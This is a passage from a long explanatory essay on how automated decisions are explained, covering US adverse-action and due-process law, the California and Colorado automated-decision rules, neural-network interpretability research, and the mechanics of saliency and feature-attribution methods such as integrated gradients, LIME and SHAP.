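The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the Bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" and said that it would continue reviewing the documents.

The withdrawal did not change the underlying law. The circulars stated that they imposed no legal requirements, and most of their argument came from Regulation B and its commentary, which the Bureau was still publishing in August 2026. A November 2025 proposal to amend Regulation B dealt with discrimination claims and special lending programmes, not with the content of notices. A lender still has to give accurate reasons, whatever model it uses. But the withdrawal removed the explicit statement about validating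 post-hoc explanations, and the regulation contains nothing equally direct. A lender could now argue more easily that a widely used tool is accurate enough, and an applicant would have to persuade a court that it isn't.

### Due process and secret formulas

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. It binds public bodies, so the loan applicant can't use it against a private bank, but someone who loses a public job or benefit can often use it against the government. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much process a person is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. An explanation matters mainly as a safeguard against mistakes.

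Eric Loomis brought and lost the best-known case about a secret algorithm. In 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged him in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser offences, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, the proprietary risk model discussed earlier, which rated him a high risk on all three of its measures of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores in ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

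In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he could not test the accuracy of his COMPAS scores because the developer kept the weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld his sentence. Loomis had seen the scores and could check their inputs, which came from his own answers and his public criminal record. The trial judge had also said that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS.

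The court did bar judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Reports that contain COMPAS scores must also include a warning to judges that the method is secret, that nobody had yet validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised concerns about its treatment of minority offenders.

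This is a weak check. Loomis could have corrected a wrongly recorded arrest, but he could not find out whether the software had given an arrest too much weight or added up the points correctly. With a readable points table, the defence could have examined both. A judge who reads the warnings knows to be cautious, but not how far a particular score might be wrong.

A federal court in Texas was less willing to accept secrecy in a scoring system used to dismiss teachers. Houston's school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical model from the software company SAS that estimates how much a teacher has added to pupils' test results. The district aimed to dismiss most of the teachers it rated ineffective under the model. Teachers received their scores, but SAS treated the software and formulas as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could recalculate a score.

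In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the judge found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct, and allowed their claim of unfair procedure to go to trial. The district did not check the scores itself. It also acknowledged that it could not promptly fix a mistake, because correcting one teacher's score meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores.

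The same judge rejected the teachers' argument that the model was too irrational for the district to use at all. A public body may therefore use a crude measure, but it cannot easily dismiss people based on a score that nobody outside the supplier can verify. SAS also did not have to publish its formula. The judge observed that the remedy for an unfair policy was to overturn the policy, which would leave the trade secrets intact. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

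The problem was harsher in disability benefits because the people affected often cannot manage an appeal alone. Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When some budgets fell sharply, the state sent notices that gave the new figure but not the reason for the drop, and it at first treated the formula as a trade secret. In 2015, a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped the cuts until the state sent better notices.

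Once the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained the formula, they could challenge it directly. The state had built it from incomplete records and discarded many of them. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the federal district court held that the budget tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, and that those people had no adequate way to challenge the results. Better letters alone would not have solved the problem, because the formula would still have given people the wrong budgets.

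In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' judgements about hours of home care with an algorithm, and many disabled people lost hours. Litigation revealed programming mistakes in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order against the new system on the separate ground that the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting the rule. Although the case was not decided on due process, it shows that access to a system's workings can reveal mistakes that a patient would have no reason to suspect if she knew only that her "assessment answers" had reduced her hours.

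These courts asked whether the person could see the information used, whether anyone could verify the result, and whether someone with authority could correct it. None prescribed a technical method of explanation. A feature attribution might help someone challenge a decision, but it would not have resolved the Houston teachers' main complaint. Even if SAS had supplied one for every score, the teachers would have had to trust SAS's calculation of the attribution too. The comparison list and formula that the Vienna expert recommended in CK's case would have suited the teachers better than the intelligible summary that the CJEU required.

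### California and Colorado

California's rules apply to private businesses covered by its consumer privacy act, broadly large companies and those that trade heavily in personal data. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares these rules with Colorado's. California regulates software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The rules do not apply if a person who understands the software's output analyses it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

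Before using such a system, a business must tell people what kinds of data affect its output and how the business will use that output. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed her information, including what the output was and which parameters produced it. This right is the closest American counterpart to the European right to information about the logic involved. The business must also let people opt out or appeal to a human who can overturn the decision, with exceptions for some hiring and admissions tools.

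These rules may not help the loan applicant much, even though lending is on the list. California's privacy act exempts much of the personal data that federal financial privacy law already covers, so a bank could argue that the rules don't apply to her application file. A rejected job applicant or tenant is more likely to benefit.

Colorado lawmakers postponed the state's 2024 AI Act from February to June 2026, then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act*, the new law drops the old one's impact assessments, risk-management programmes and duty of reasonable care. Its remaining requirements mostly concern disclosure.

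The new law covers more systems than California's rules do, because the software only has to "materially influence" a decision. It also covers insurance and public benefits, and has no exemption for small organisations. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, the organisation must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. The person can then ask for the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. They can correct factual errors in that data, but not a score or prediction. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, although the organisation has to offer this only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

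The reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the system's output, but the statute does not clearly give the same information to the person affected. Draft rules that the Colorado Attorney General (2026) filed on 11 August would require organisations to give that person the principal reasons for the outcome. MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* reports that generic references to "internal policies" would not be enough, which is close to the wording of Regulation B. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), the law firm Fisher Phillips advised employers that they could not use a tool if its vendor was unable to produce those reasons.

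The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on 26 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that several provisions went beyond the statute, and asked for at least another year to comply. The attorney general's office kept the January date but said it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations".

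Individuals cannot sue under the Colorado law. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and until 2030 the office must first give an organisation 60 days to correct any fixable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). ECOA remains the stronger law for credit applicants because it lets them sue lenders. A lender's federal notice can also serve as its Colorado notice if it contains everything Colorado requires.

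### One refusal, written both ways

The difference between the American and European approaches is easiest to see in a letter. The bank whose model relied on postcodes could satisfy the American duty to give reasons with something like this:

> We are unable to approve your application for a loan. The principal reason for our decision was the location of your home (postcode).

A letter that followed the CJEU's reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would probably need to say more:

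> Our system estimated a 62 percent chance that you would repay this loan. We lend when the estimate is above 70 percent. The system used your income, your debts, your time in your current job and your postcode. Your postcode lowered the estimate most. With a different postcode that we tested, and all your other details unchanged, the estimate would have been 81 percent and we would have approved the loan. Doubling your income would have raised it only to 63 percent.

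Both letters are faithful, and both reveal the fact she would most want to dispute. The American one is easier to obtain, because within 30 days she receives either the reasons or instructions for getting them, whether or not a human was involved in the decision. In Europe she would usually have to ask, but the European letter is more useful for recourse.

To contest the refusal with either letter, she would still need evidence that people in her postcode repay more often than the model predicts, or that she would repay despite living there. In the United States, she might also argue that relying on postcodes that closely track race is unlawful discrimination. The bank cannot avoid that claim by disclosing the postcode accurately, and the short American letter would at least give her lawyer a starting point.

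## Why are convolutional networks hard to explain?

The bank could write either of those letters because its model takes in named facts. An engineer could change the postcode, run the model again and report the new score. The X-ray model takes in pixels, and changing one pixel rarely makes a difference a doctor would notice. To explain its output, someone has to work out how the network turned a million brightness values into a single score.

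### From pixels to a score

A convolutional network starts with filters, which are small grids of numbers. The filter below detects vertical edges. The patch comes from a greyscale image, where 0 is black and 9 is white, and contains a thin bright line.

```
patch          filter         responses

1 2 9 1        -1  0  1        22  -3
1 2 8 0        -1  0  1        21  -3
2 1 9 1        -1  0  1
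1 1 8 0
```

The network places the filter over the top-left 3 by 3 block, multiplies each pixel by the filter number above it and adds up the results: −1 − 1 − 2 + 9 + 8 + 9 = 22. The middle column adds nothing because its filter numbers are zero. The network then slides the filter along by one pixel and repeats the calculation. A large positive sum means the image gets brighter from left to right, and a negative one means it gets darker.

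The network then applies a non-linear function, usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so the four responses become 22, 0, 21 and 0. Without such functions, all the layers would be equivalent to one weighted sum of the pixels. Max pooling then keeps only the largest number in each 2 by 2 block, here 22. This preserves the information that there is an edge somewhere in the patch, but not its exact position.

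A real layer applies dozens or hundreds of filters, and the next layer applies its own filters to their responses. Two stacked 3 by 3 filters cover a 5 by 5 area of the image, three cover 7 by 7, and pooling widens the area further. Early filters often detect edges and colours, while later ones may respond to fur or wheels. The numbers in the filters are parameters that the network learns in training, so nobody designs the filters.

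The last layer gives each class a score, *z*, a weighted sum of the previous layer's responses. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each class's e^*z* by the sum of e^*z* over all classes. If the X-ray model scores "pneumonia" at 2 and "no pneumonia" at 1, the probability of pneumonia is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73.

### 138 million numbers

VGG16, a well-known network that Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman built at Oxford in 2014, sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It has 13 convolutional layers, three other layers and 138,357,544 parameters. At 5,000 numbers a page, printing the parameters would take almost 28,000 pages.

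With enough time, a reader could use the printout to reproduce any of the network's outputs. But the AI company Anthropic noted, in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, that researchers can know the arithmetic exactly and still not know why it produces the behaviour they see.

In the points table, three years in the same job earned 20 points. A weight in VGG16's second layer instead multiplies the response of one first-layer filter, and the weight's effect on the result depends on every later layer. Even the size of the weight means little on its own, because an engineer could double all the numbers in one filter, halve the numbers that the next layer applies to its responses, and get exactly the same output for every image.

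Researchers therefore mostly study neurons instead of weights. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) defines a neuron as a single unit that takes inputs from several others and puts out one number. Neurons are easier to interpret because a researcher can collect the images that make one respond strongly and look for what those images share. But *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) notes that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. It describes a proposed reason, superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

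Suppose two neurons represent three concepts. Fur produces the values (1, 0), wheels produce (0, 1) and water produces (0.7, 0.7). A researcher who sees 0.7 on the first neuron cannot tell water from faint fur without checking the second. Even both values together can be ambiguous, because faint fur next to faint wheels can also produce (0.7, 0.7).

The effect of one feature can also depend on another. For example, a neuron might output max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 if the X-ray shows a hazy patch and *b* is 1 if the patch has a blurred border. The output is 1 only when both signs are present. Removing either one reduces it to 0, so each seems responsible for the whole output. A feature attribution has to divide that 1 between the two signs, but nothing in the network determines how.

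### Patterns that people do not notice

A network may also rely on a pattern that nobody thought to look for, which can be useful. Müller describes researchers who analysed premature babies' monitoring data, most of which hospitals had been discarding, and found warning signs of potentially fatal conditions before any symptoms appeared. Relying on such a pattern becomes a problem when it holds in the training data but fails elsewhere, or when people assume that the network uses the same features they do.

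In the best-known demonstration, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on images whose shape and texture suggested different labels. They made the images with style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface texture of another. For a picture of a cat with elephant skin, the standard network ResNet-50 put the probability of "Indian elephant" at 63.9 percent. The next most probable labels were indri, a kind of lemur, and black swan, which left almost no probability for any kind of cat.

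Across the whole set, among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96 percent of people's answers and about 22 percent of ResNet-50's matched the shape. The researchers then retrained the same architecture on repainted photographs, in which texture no longer indicated the answer, and the share rose to about 81 percent. So a convolutional network can learn to use shape, but ordinary training had not taught this one to do so.

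In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Not Biased Towards Texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed how general the result is, arguing that forcing a choice between conflicting cues had distorted it. They removed shape, texture or colour information from images and measured how much performance fell. On everyday photographs, CNNs relied mostly on local shape, while medical-imaging models relied more on colour. The older finding still shows how a person can misread a correct answer. Someone who saw a network correctly label an ordinary cat would have had no reason to suspect that the animal's outline counted for so little.

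In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. They trained a CNN on images from Mount Sinai Hospital, where about 34 percent showed pneumonia, and the National Institutes of Health, where about 1 percent did. The probability that the CNN would rank a random pneumonia case above a random case without pneumonia was 0.931 on new images from those two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

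A CNN could also identify which of the two hospital systems an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. Heatmaps suggested that one clue to the hospital was the metal marker that technicians place at the edge of an image to show left and right. This doesn't prove that the pneumonia model used the hospital in every case, but training a model to reduce its errors would strongly favor doing so.

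*AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) reports the same kind of fault in Covid-19 detectors. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Testing a model at new hospitals can reveal that it has learned a shortcut, but not which one or whether it affected a particular patient's result.

### Boosted trees and language models

Lenders often use boosted trees, which are large sets of small decision trees trained one at a time, each to correct the errors of those before it. These models avoid the first obstacle, because every split refers to a named fact, such as "income below £25,000", but they don't avoid the others. A model with 500 trees of 64 endpoints each has 32,000 endpoints, and an applicant's score is the sum of the values at 500 of them, one from each tree. Income may count against her in one tree and for her in another,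 depending on her debts. The model can also learn shortcuts, as the bank's did with postcodes.

All the obstacles also apply to large language models, such as one that ranks job applications. Its input is easier to read than pixels, but the effect of a word depends heavily on the words around it. For example, the applicant is the leader in "led a team" but not in "was led by a team". The model may also respond to phrasing that is irrelevant to the job. It can write a fluent explanation of its ranking, but that explanation needs to be tested for faithfulness like any other.

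### The dispute over readable neurons

Until recently, most researchers thought individual neurons were a poor place to look for explanations. Anthropic's influential *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) split a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 "features", for things such as DNA sequences and legal language. It used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the layer's activity from a few features at a time. A human rater who did not know which were features and which were neurons found the features much easier to interpret.

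In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the AI interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had given up too early on understanding individual neurons. The most famous example of a neuron that seemed to respond to unrelated things, in an image CNN called InceptionV1, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both.

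Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata estimates that 99 to 100 percent are easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Cammarata presents these ideas as a working hypothesis and says that the numbers depend on where one draws the line between one job and two. The original InceptionV1 design, when retrained, still produces deep layers that are hard to interpret, so a hospital with an older network can't assume that its neurons are readable.

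Other studies of language models have found similar results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that descriptions in terms of neurons can be as sparse as those from sparse autoencoders. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a single neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. Goodfire's follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reported that written descriptions of neurons could predict with 95 percent accuracy whether they would fire in a passage, when tested against random text, but also found that some neurons do have unrelated functions.

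Not everyone thinks this changes much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* quotes Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because researchers could recognise most of a model's parts and still not understand how they work together.

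Recent tests of concept-finding tools on vision models are less encouraging. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on vision transformers, a newer type of image model that splits a picture into patches. They gave a language model captions of the patches that activated a feature, then used it to name the concept and predict the feature's activity on other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was below 0.5 in all 27 combinations of model, autoencoder and dataset, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. The standard measures of interpretability also mostly gave conflicting results.

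The captions lose visual detail, so the test itself may have caused some of the low scores. The researchers checked the test against people, but with only 16 participants and two features. Most participants correctly recognised these as "branches" and "water". The study also did not test the models' own neurons, so it doesn't contradict Cammarata. But it does undermine the assumption that a tool which accurately rebuilds a network's activity has also found concepts that people can use.

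### From a neuron to a decision

Even if Cammarata is right and a hospital has a reliable label for every neuron in its X-ray model, it would still have to work out why the model flagged a particular patient. Suppose one neuron, labelled "haze", has a value of 6 on the patient's X-ray, and another, labelled "metal marker", has a value of 2. If the pneumonia score multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 3, the haze adds 0.6 and the marker adds 6. An engineer who explained the decision to the doctor by listing the most active neurons would wrongly put haze first, although the marker added ten times as much to the score.

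Shone and Dunlap found a case of this gap between what activates a neuron and what it contributes. One neuron in a Llama language model adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, but the automatic description of when it fires does not mention John. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a neuron may matter even if switching it off alone has no effect.

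A full explanation may also have to cover a very large number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a forum post replying to Goodfire, counts how many neurons a language model must keep to predict each word or part of a word almost as well as it does with all of them. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 and the largest about 286,000. Many of those probably handle routine matters such as grammar, so a useful explanation could be much shorter, but someone would have to decide which neurons to leave out.

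Saliency methods sidestep the naming of neurons. They start from one score for one image and estimate how much each pixel mattered to it.

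## How are saliency maps and feature scores computed?

A pixel can matter to a model's score in several senses. Changing it slightly might change the score a lot, blanking it out might lower the score, or part of a high score might be attributable to it. Each attribution method defines one of these senses precisely, and different methods can give different results for the same model and image.

A model with two inputs is enough to show the differences. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use one that outputs the smaller of 1 and *a* + *b*:

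```
f(a, b) = min(1, a + b)
```

Suppose *a* is 1 if an X-ray shows haze in the left lung, and *b* is 1 if it shows haze in the right lung. Haze in either lung is enough to bring the output to 1, and haze in the other doesn't raise it further. If a patient has haze in both lungs, *a* = *b* = 1 and the output is 1.

The most obvious test is occlusion, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image networks. An engineer covers part of the image, runs the network again and records how far the output falls. This can miss features that matter together. If the output is min(1, left + right), where each term is 1 when that lung shows a patch and 0 when it doesn't, then covering either lung of a patient with both patches leaves the output at 1. Occlusion therefore scores each patch at 0, although the output would fall to 0 if both were absent.

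### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one input changes by a tiny amount. Software can find the gradients for every pixel in one backward pass through the network. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned them into a saliency map:

```
M(i, j) = the largest |∂S_c / ∂I(i, j, k)| over the colour channels k
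```

*S_c* is the network's score for class *c* before softmax, and *I*(*i*, *j*, *k*) is the brightness of colour channel *k* at row *i* and column *j*. The vertical bars remove any minus signs. The map shows which pixels would need to change least to move the score most.

A gradient measures how the score responds to small changes in the input, so it can miss the evidence that produced the score. This problem, which researchers call saturation, occurs in the two-input example, where *a* + *b* is 2. A slight change to either input leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are 0.

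Gradient maps also look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, altered a photograph by an amount too small for a person to see, and the gradients for a single pixel swung sharply even though the network kept the correct label. Their remedy was to add random noise to copies of the image and average the resulting maps:

```
SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × the sum of M_c(x + noise) over n noisy copies
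```

Here *x* is the image, *M_c* is the gradient map for class *c*, and the noise comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. Smilkov and colleagues recommend setting *σ* at 10 to 20 percent of the image's brightness range, and saw little change in the map beyond 50 copies. The averaged map shows how sensitive the score is, on average, across images close to *x*. Averaging solves saturation only if the noise is large enough to move some copies out of the flat region. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some noisy copies contain values outside the valid pixel range, which adds noise to the map.

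Smilkov and colleagues chose these settings by eye, partly judging whether the highlights fell on the object instead of the background. This criterion favours plausible maps, because a faithful map would fail it if the network relied on the background.

Developers can also get cleaner maps by changing how they train the model. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) tried adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, this concentrated the maps on fewer pixels but cut accuracy from 90.9 to 80.5 percent.

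### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed saturation by looking at more than the final image. Their method, integrated gradients, needs a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For images they use a black picture. The software fades the baseline into the real image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient over the steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change in brightness:

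```
IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x − x')) / ∂x_i dα
```

*F* is the model's output, *x_i* is the value of pixel *i* in the image and *x'_i* is its value in the baseline. *α* runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image, and the integral is the average gradient along that path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 percent.

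In the two-input example, the baseline is (0, 0), a patient with clear lungs. Along the path from the baseline, both inputs equal *α* and the output is min(1, 2*α*), which rises until *α* reaches 0.5 and then stays flat. Each input's gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, so each input gets a score of 0.5.

The two scores add up to 1, the difference between the outputs for the patient and for the baseline. In general, integrated gradients scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, a property called completeness. The method therefore divides that difference among the pixels for the case where the whole image fades in evenly.

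### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score itself, which they call the relevance of the output. They pass it back one layer at a time. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

```
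R_(i←j) = (x_i × w_ij / z_j) × R_j
```

*R_j* is the relevance of neuron *j*, *x_i* is the output of neuron *i* in the previous layer, and *w_ij* is the weight on the connection between them. *z_j* is the total input to neuron *j*, including any constant. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive relevances of 4 and 2. Tracing the score back through the network by this rule assigns each pixel a share of it.

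The shares can become very large when *z_j* is close to zero. Bach and colleagues offer variants that enlarge the denominator slightly or treat positive and negative contributions separately. They define the method as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy, so two engineers using it can get different maps.

Such details can change the scores in the two-input example, which a network can compute as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). At *a* = *b* = 1 the ReLU outputs 0, so the whole score comes from the constant 1 and the basic rule passes nothing back to either input. Bach and colleagues also allow an engineer to share the relevance of constants among each neuron's inputs, which gives *a* and *b* 0.5 each.

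Sundararajan and colleagues object that the method can assign different scores in two networks that give identical outputs for every input. A bank using the method could therefore rewrite its software without changing any decisions, yet give different reasons for them. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same objection to DeepLIFT, a method from Shrikumar and colleagues that passes differences from a baseline back through the network.

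### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the filters of the last convolutional layer instead of with pixels. Each filter in that layer produces a grid of responses that still roughly matches positions in the image. Grad-CAM gives every filter a weight and then adds up the weighted grids:

```
α_k = (1/Z) × Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c / ∂A_k(i, j)

L(i, j) = ReLU( Σ_k α_k × A_k(i, j) )
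```

*A_k*(*i*, *j*) is the response of filter *k* in one cell of the grid, *y_c* is the score for class *c* before softmax, and *Z* is the number of cells. The weight *α_k* is the average gradient, which measures how much the score would rise if the filter responded slightly more strongly. The resulting map shows where the layer responded to patterns that raise the score for this class.

If the "haze" and "metal marker" neurons from the earlier example were filters in this layer, the map would colour the marker more strongly than the lung because the marker's weight is much larger. Another filter might respond to clear lung tissue and have a weight of −2. Where it responds at 4, the sum is −8, which the final ReLU turns into 0, so the map leaves out evidence against pneumonia.

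The grid is coarse. In VGG16 it has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 picture. Software enlarges the grid to fit the picture, which produces the smooth blobs that users see, so a doctor can't tell from a blob's edge where the evidence stops. Saturation can also affect Grad-CAM. If *a* and *b* were the responses of two filters in the last layer, both weights would be 0 and the map would be blank.

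### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced, needs no access to the inside of the model. It divides an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and greys out random sets of them. It then records the model's output for each altered image and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, by making this quantity as small as possible:

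```
Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z'))² + Ω(g),   where π(z) = exp(−D² / σ²)
```

The list *z'* records each patch as present (1) or grey (0), and *z* is the altered image. The model's output is *f*(*z*), and *g*(*z'*) is the simple formula's prediction of it. The weight *π*(*z*) makes images close to the original count more, where *D* is the distance from the original and *σ* is the width of the neighbourhood. *Ω* keeps the formula short, for instance by allowing only ten patches. Each patch's score is its coefficient in *g*, the short weighted sum that best imitates the model near this image.

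The two-input example has four versions, with outputs of 1, 1, 1 and 0. If all four count equally and the formula includes a constant, each patch gets a score of 0.5. If a version with one patch missing instead counts a quarter as much as the original, and the version with both missing a sixteenth as much, each patch gets 0.2. The engineer's choice of *σ* sets these weights, so it can more than halve the scores for the same model and patient.

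### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives the simplest description: put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and credit each with the change it makes when it joins. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders:

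```
φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]
```

*S* is any set of features without feature *i*, |*S*| is its size and *n* is the total number of features. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

In the two-input example, with (0, 0) as the baseline, whichever patch joins first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each patch comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of 0.5.

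*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) builds the widely used SHAP method on this idea. SHAP measures how far each feature moves a prediction from the model's average output, averaged over all orders in which the features can be added. Suppose the bank's applicants score 0.80 on average. The feature scores for the woman who got 0.62 must then add up to −0.18, perhaps with −0.17 for her postcode, −0.02 for her income and +0.01 for everything else.

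Even a picture of 100 by 100 pixels has too many possible orders of pixels to try them all. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore samples sets of features and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does, but it weights the samples so that the result approaches the Shapley values. For images, developers usually apply it to patches of pixels.

Lundberg and Lee also proved that Shapley values are the only scores of this additive kind with three properties: the scores add up to the output, absent features score 0, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients were also unique, given a different set of properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that others have found counterexamples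 to the original claims, and prove four corrected versions.

These proofs start from different requirements, so they do not show which method is right. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all the way from the baseline to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer "seems somewhat subjective".

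### What the scores are compared with

If the baseline in the two-input example is instead (1, 0), a patient with haze in the left lung only, the model's output at the baseline is already 1. Input *a* is the same in the baseline and the actual patient, and raising *b* from 0 to 1 doesn't change the output. So integrated gradients and Shapley values both give each input a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

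Both calculations are correct. With clear lungs as the baseline, the scores explain why the model flagged this patient and not a healthy one. With left-sided haze as the baseline, there is no difference to explain, because the model would flag both patients. A doctor reading the map needs to know which baseline it uses, but this is rarely shown on the map.

SHAP usually compares a case with many background cases. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that, in a common version of SHAP, an input's score is the average of the scores it gets when the case is compared with each background case separately. If half of the background patients were (0, 0) and half were (1, 0), each input would get 0.25.

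A lender can change the reasons it gives for a decision by changing the comparison group. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that if the baseline is an average person, any feature on which someone is average scores 0. An applicant's income might be average among everyone who applied but low among those the bank approved. It would count against her only if she were compared with the approved group.

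With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of 0, however the network uses it, because the factor (*x_i* − *x'_i*) is 0. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background, which such a map could never highlight. This could matter for chest X-rays, because a collapsed lung can show up as an unusually dark area.

SHAP also has to fill in the features that it treats as unknown. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) describes three ways to choose their values: draw them at random from other cases, draw them from cases that match the known features, or follow a model of what causes what. Drawing at random can produce impossible combinations, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years in the same job. The model's output for such a combination may be meaningless, but it still affects the scores.

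Matching avoids that problem, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that it can give a feature the model never uses as high a score as a correlated feature the model does use. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes this matching version as standard. A United States lender that copied the reasons for an adverse action notice from these scores could therefore name a factor that its model did not use.

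### Choices behind a heatmap

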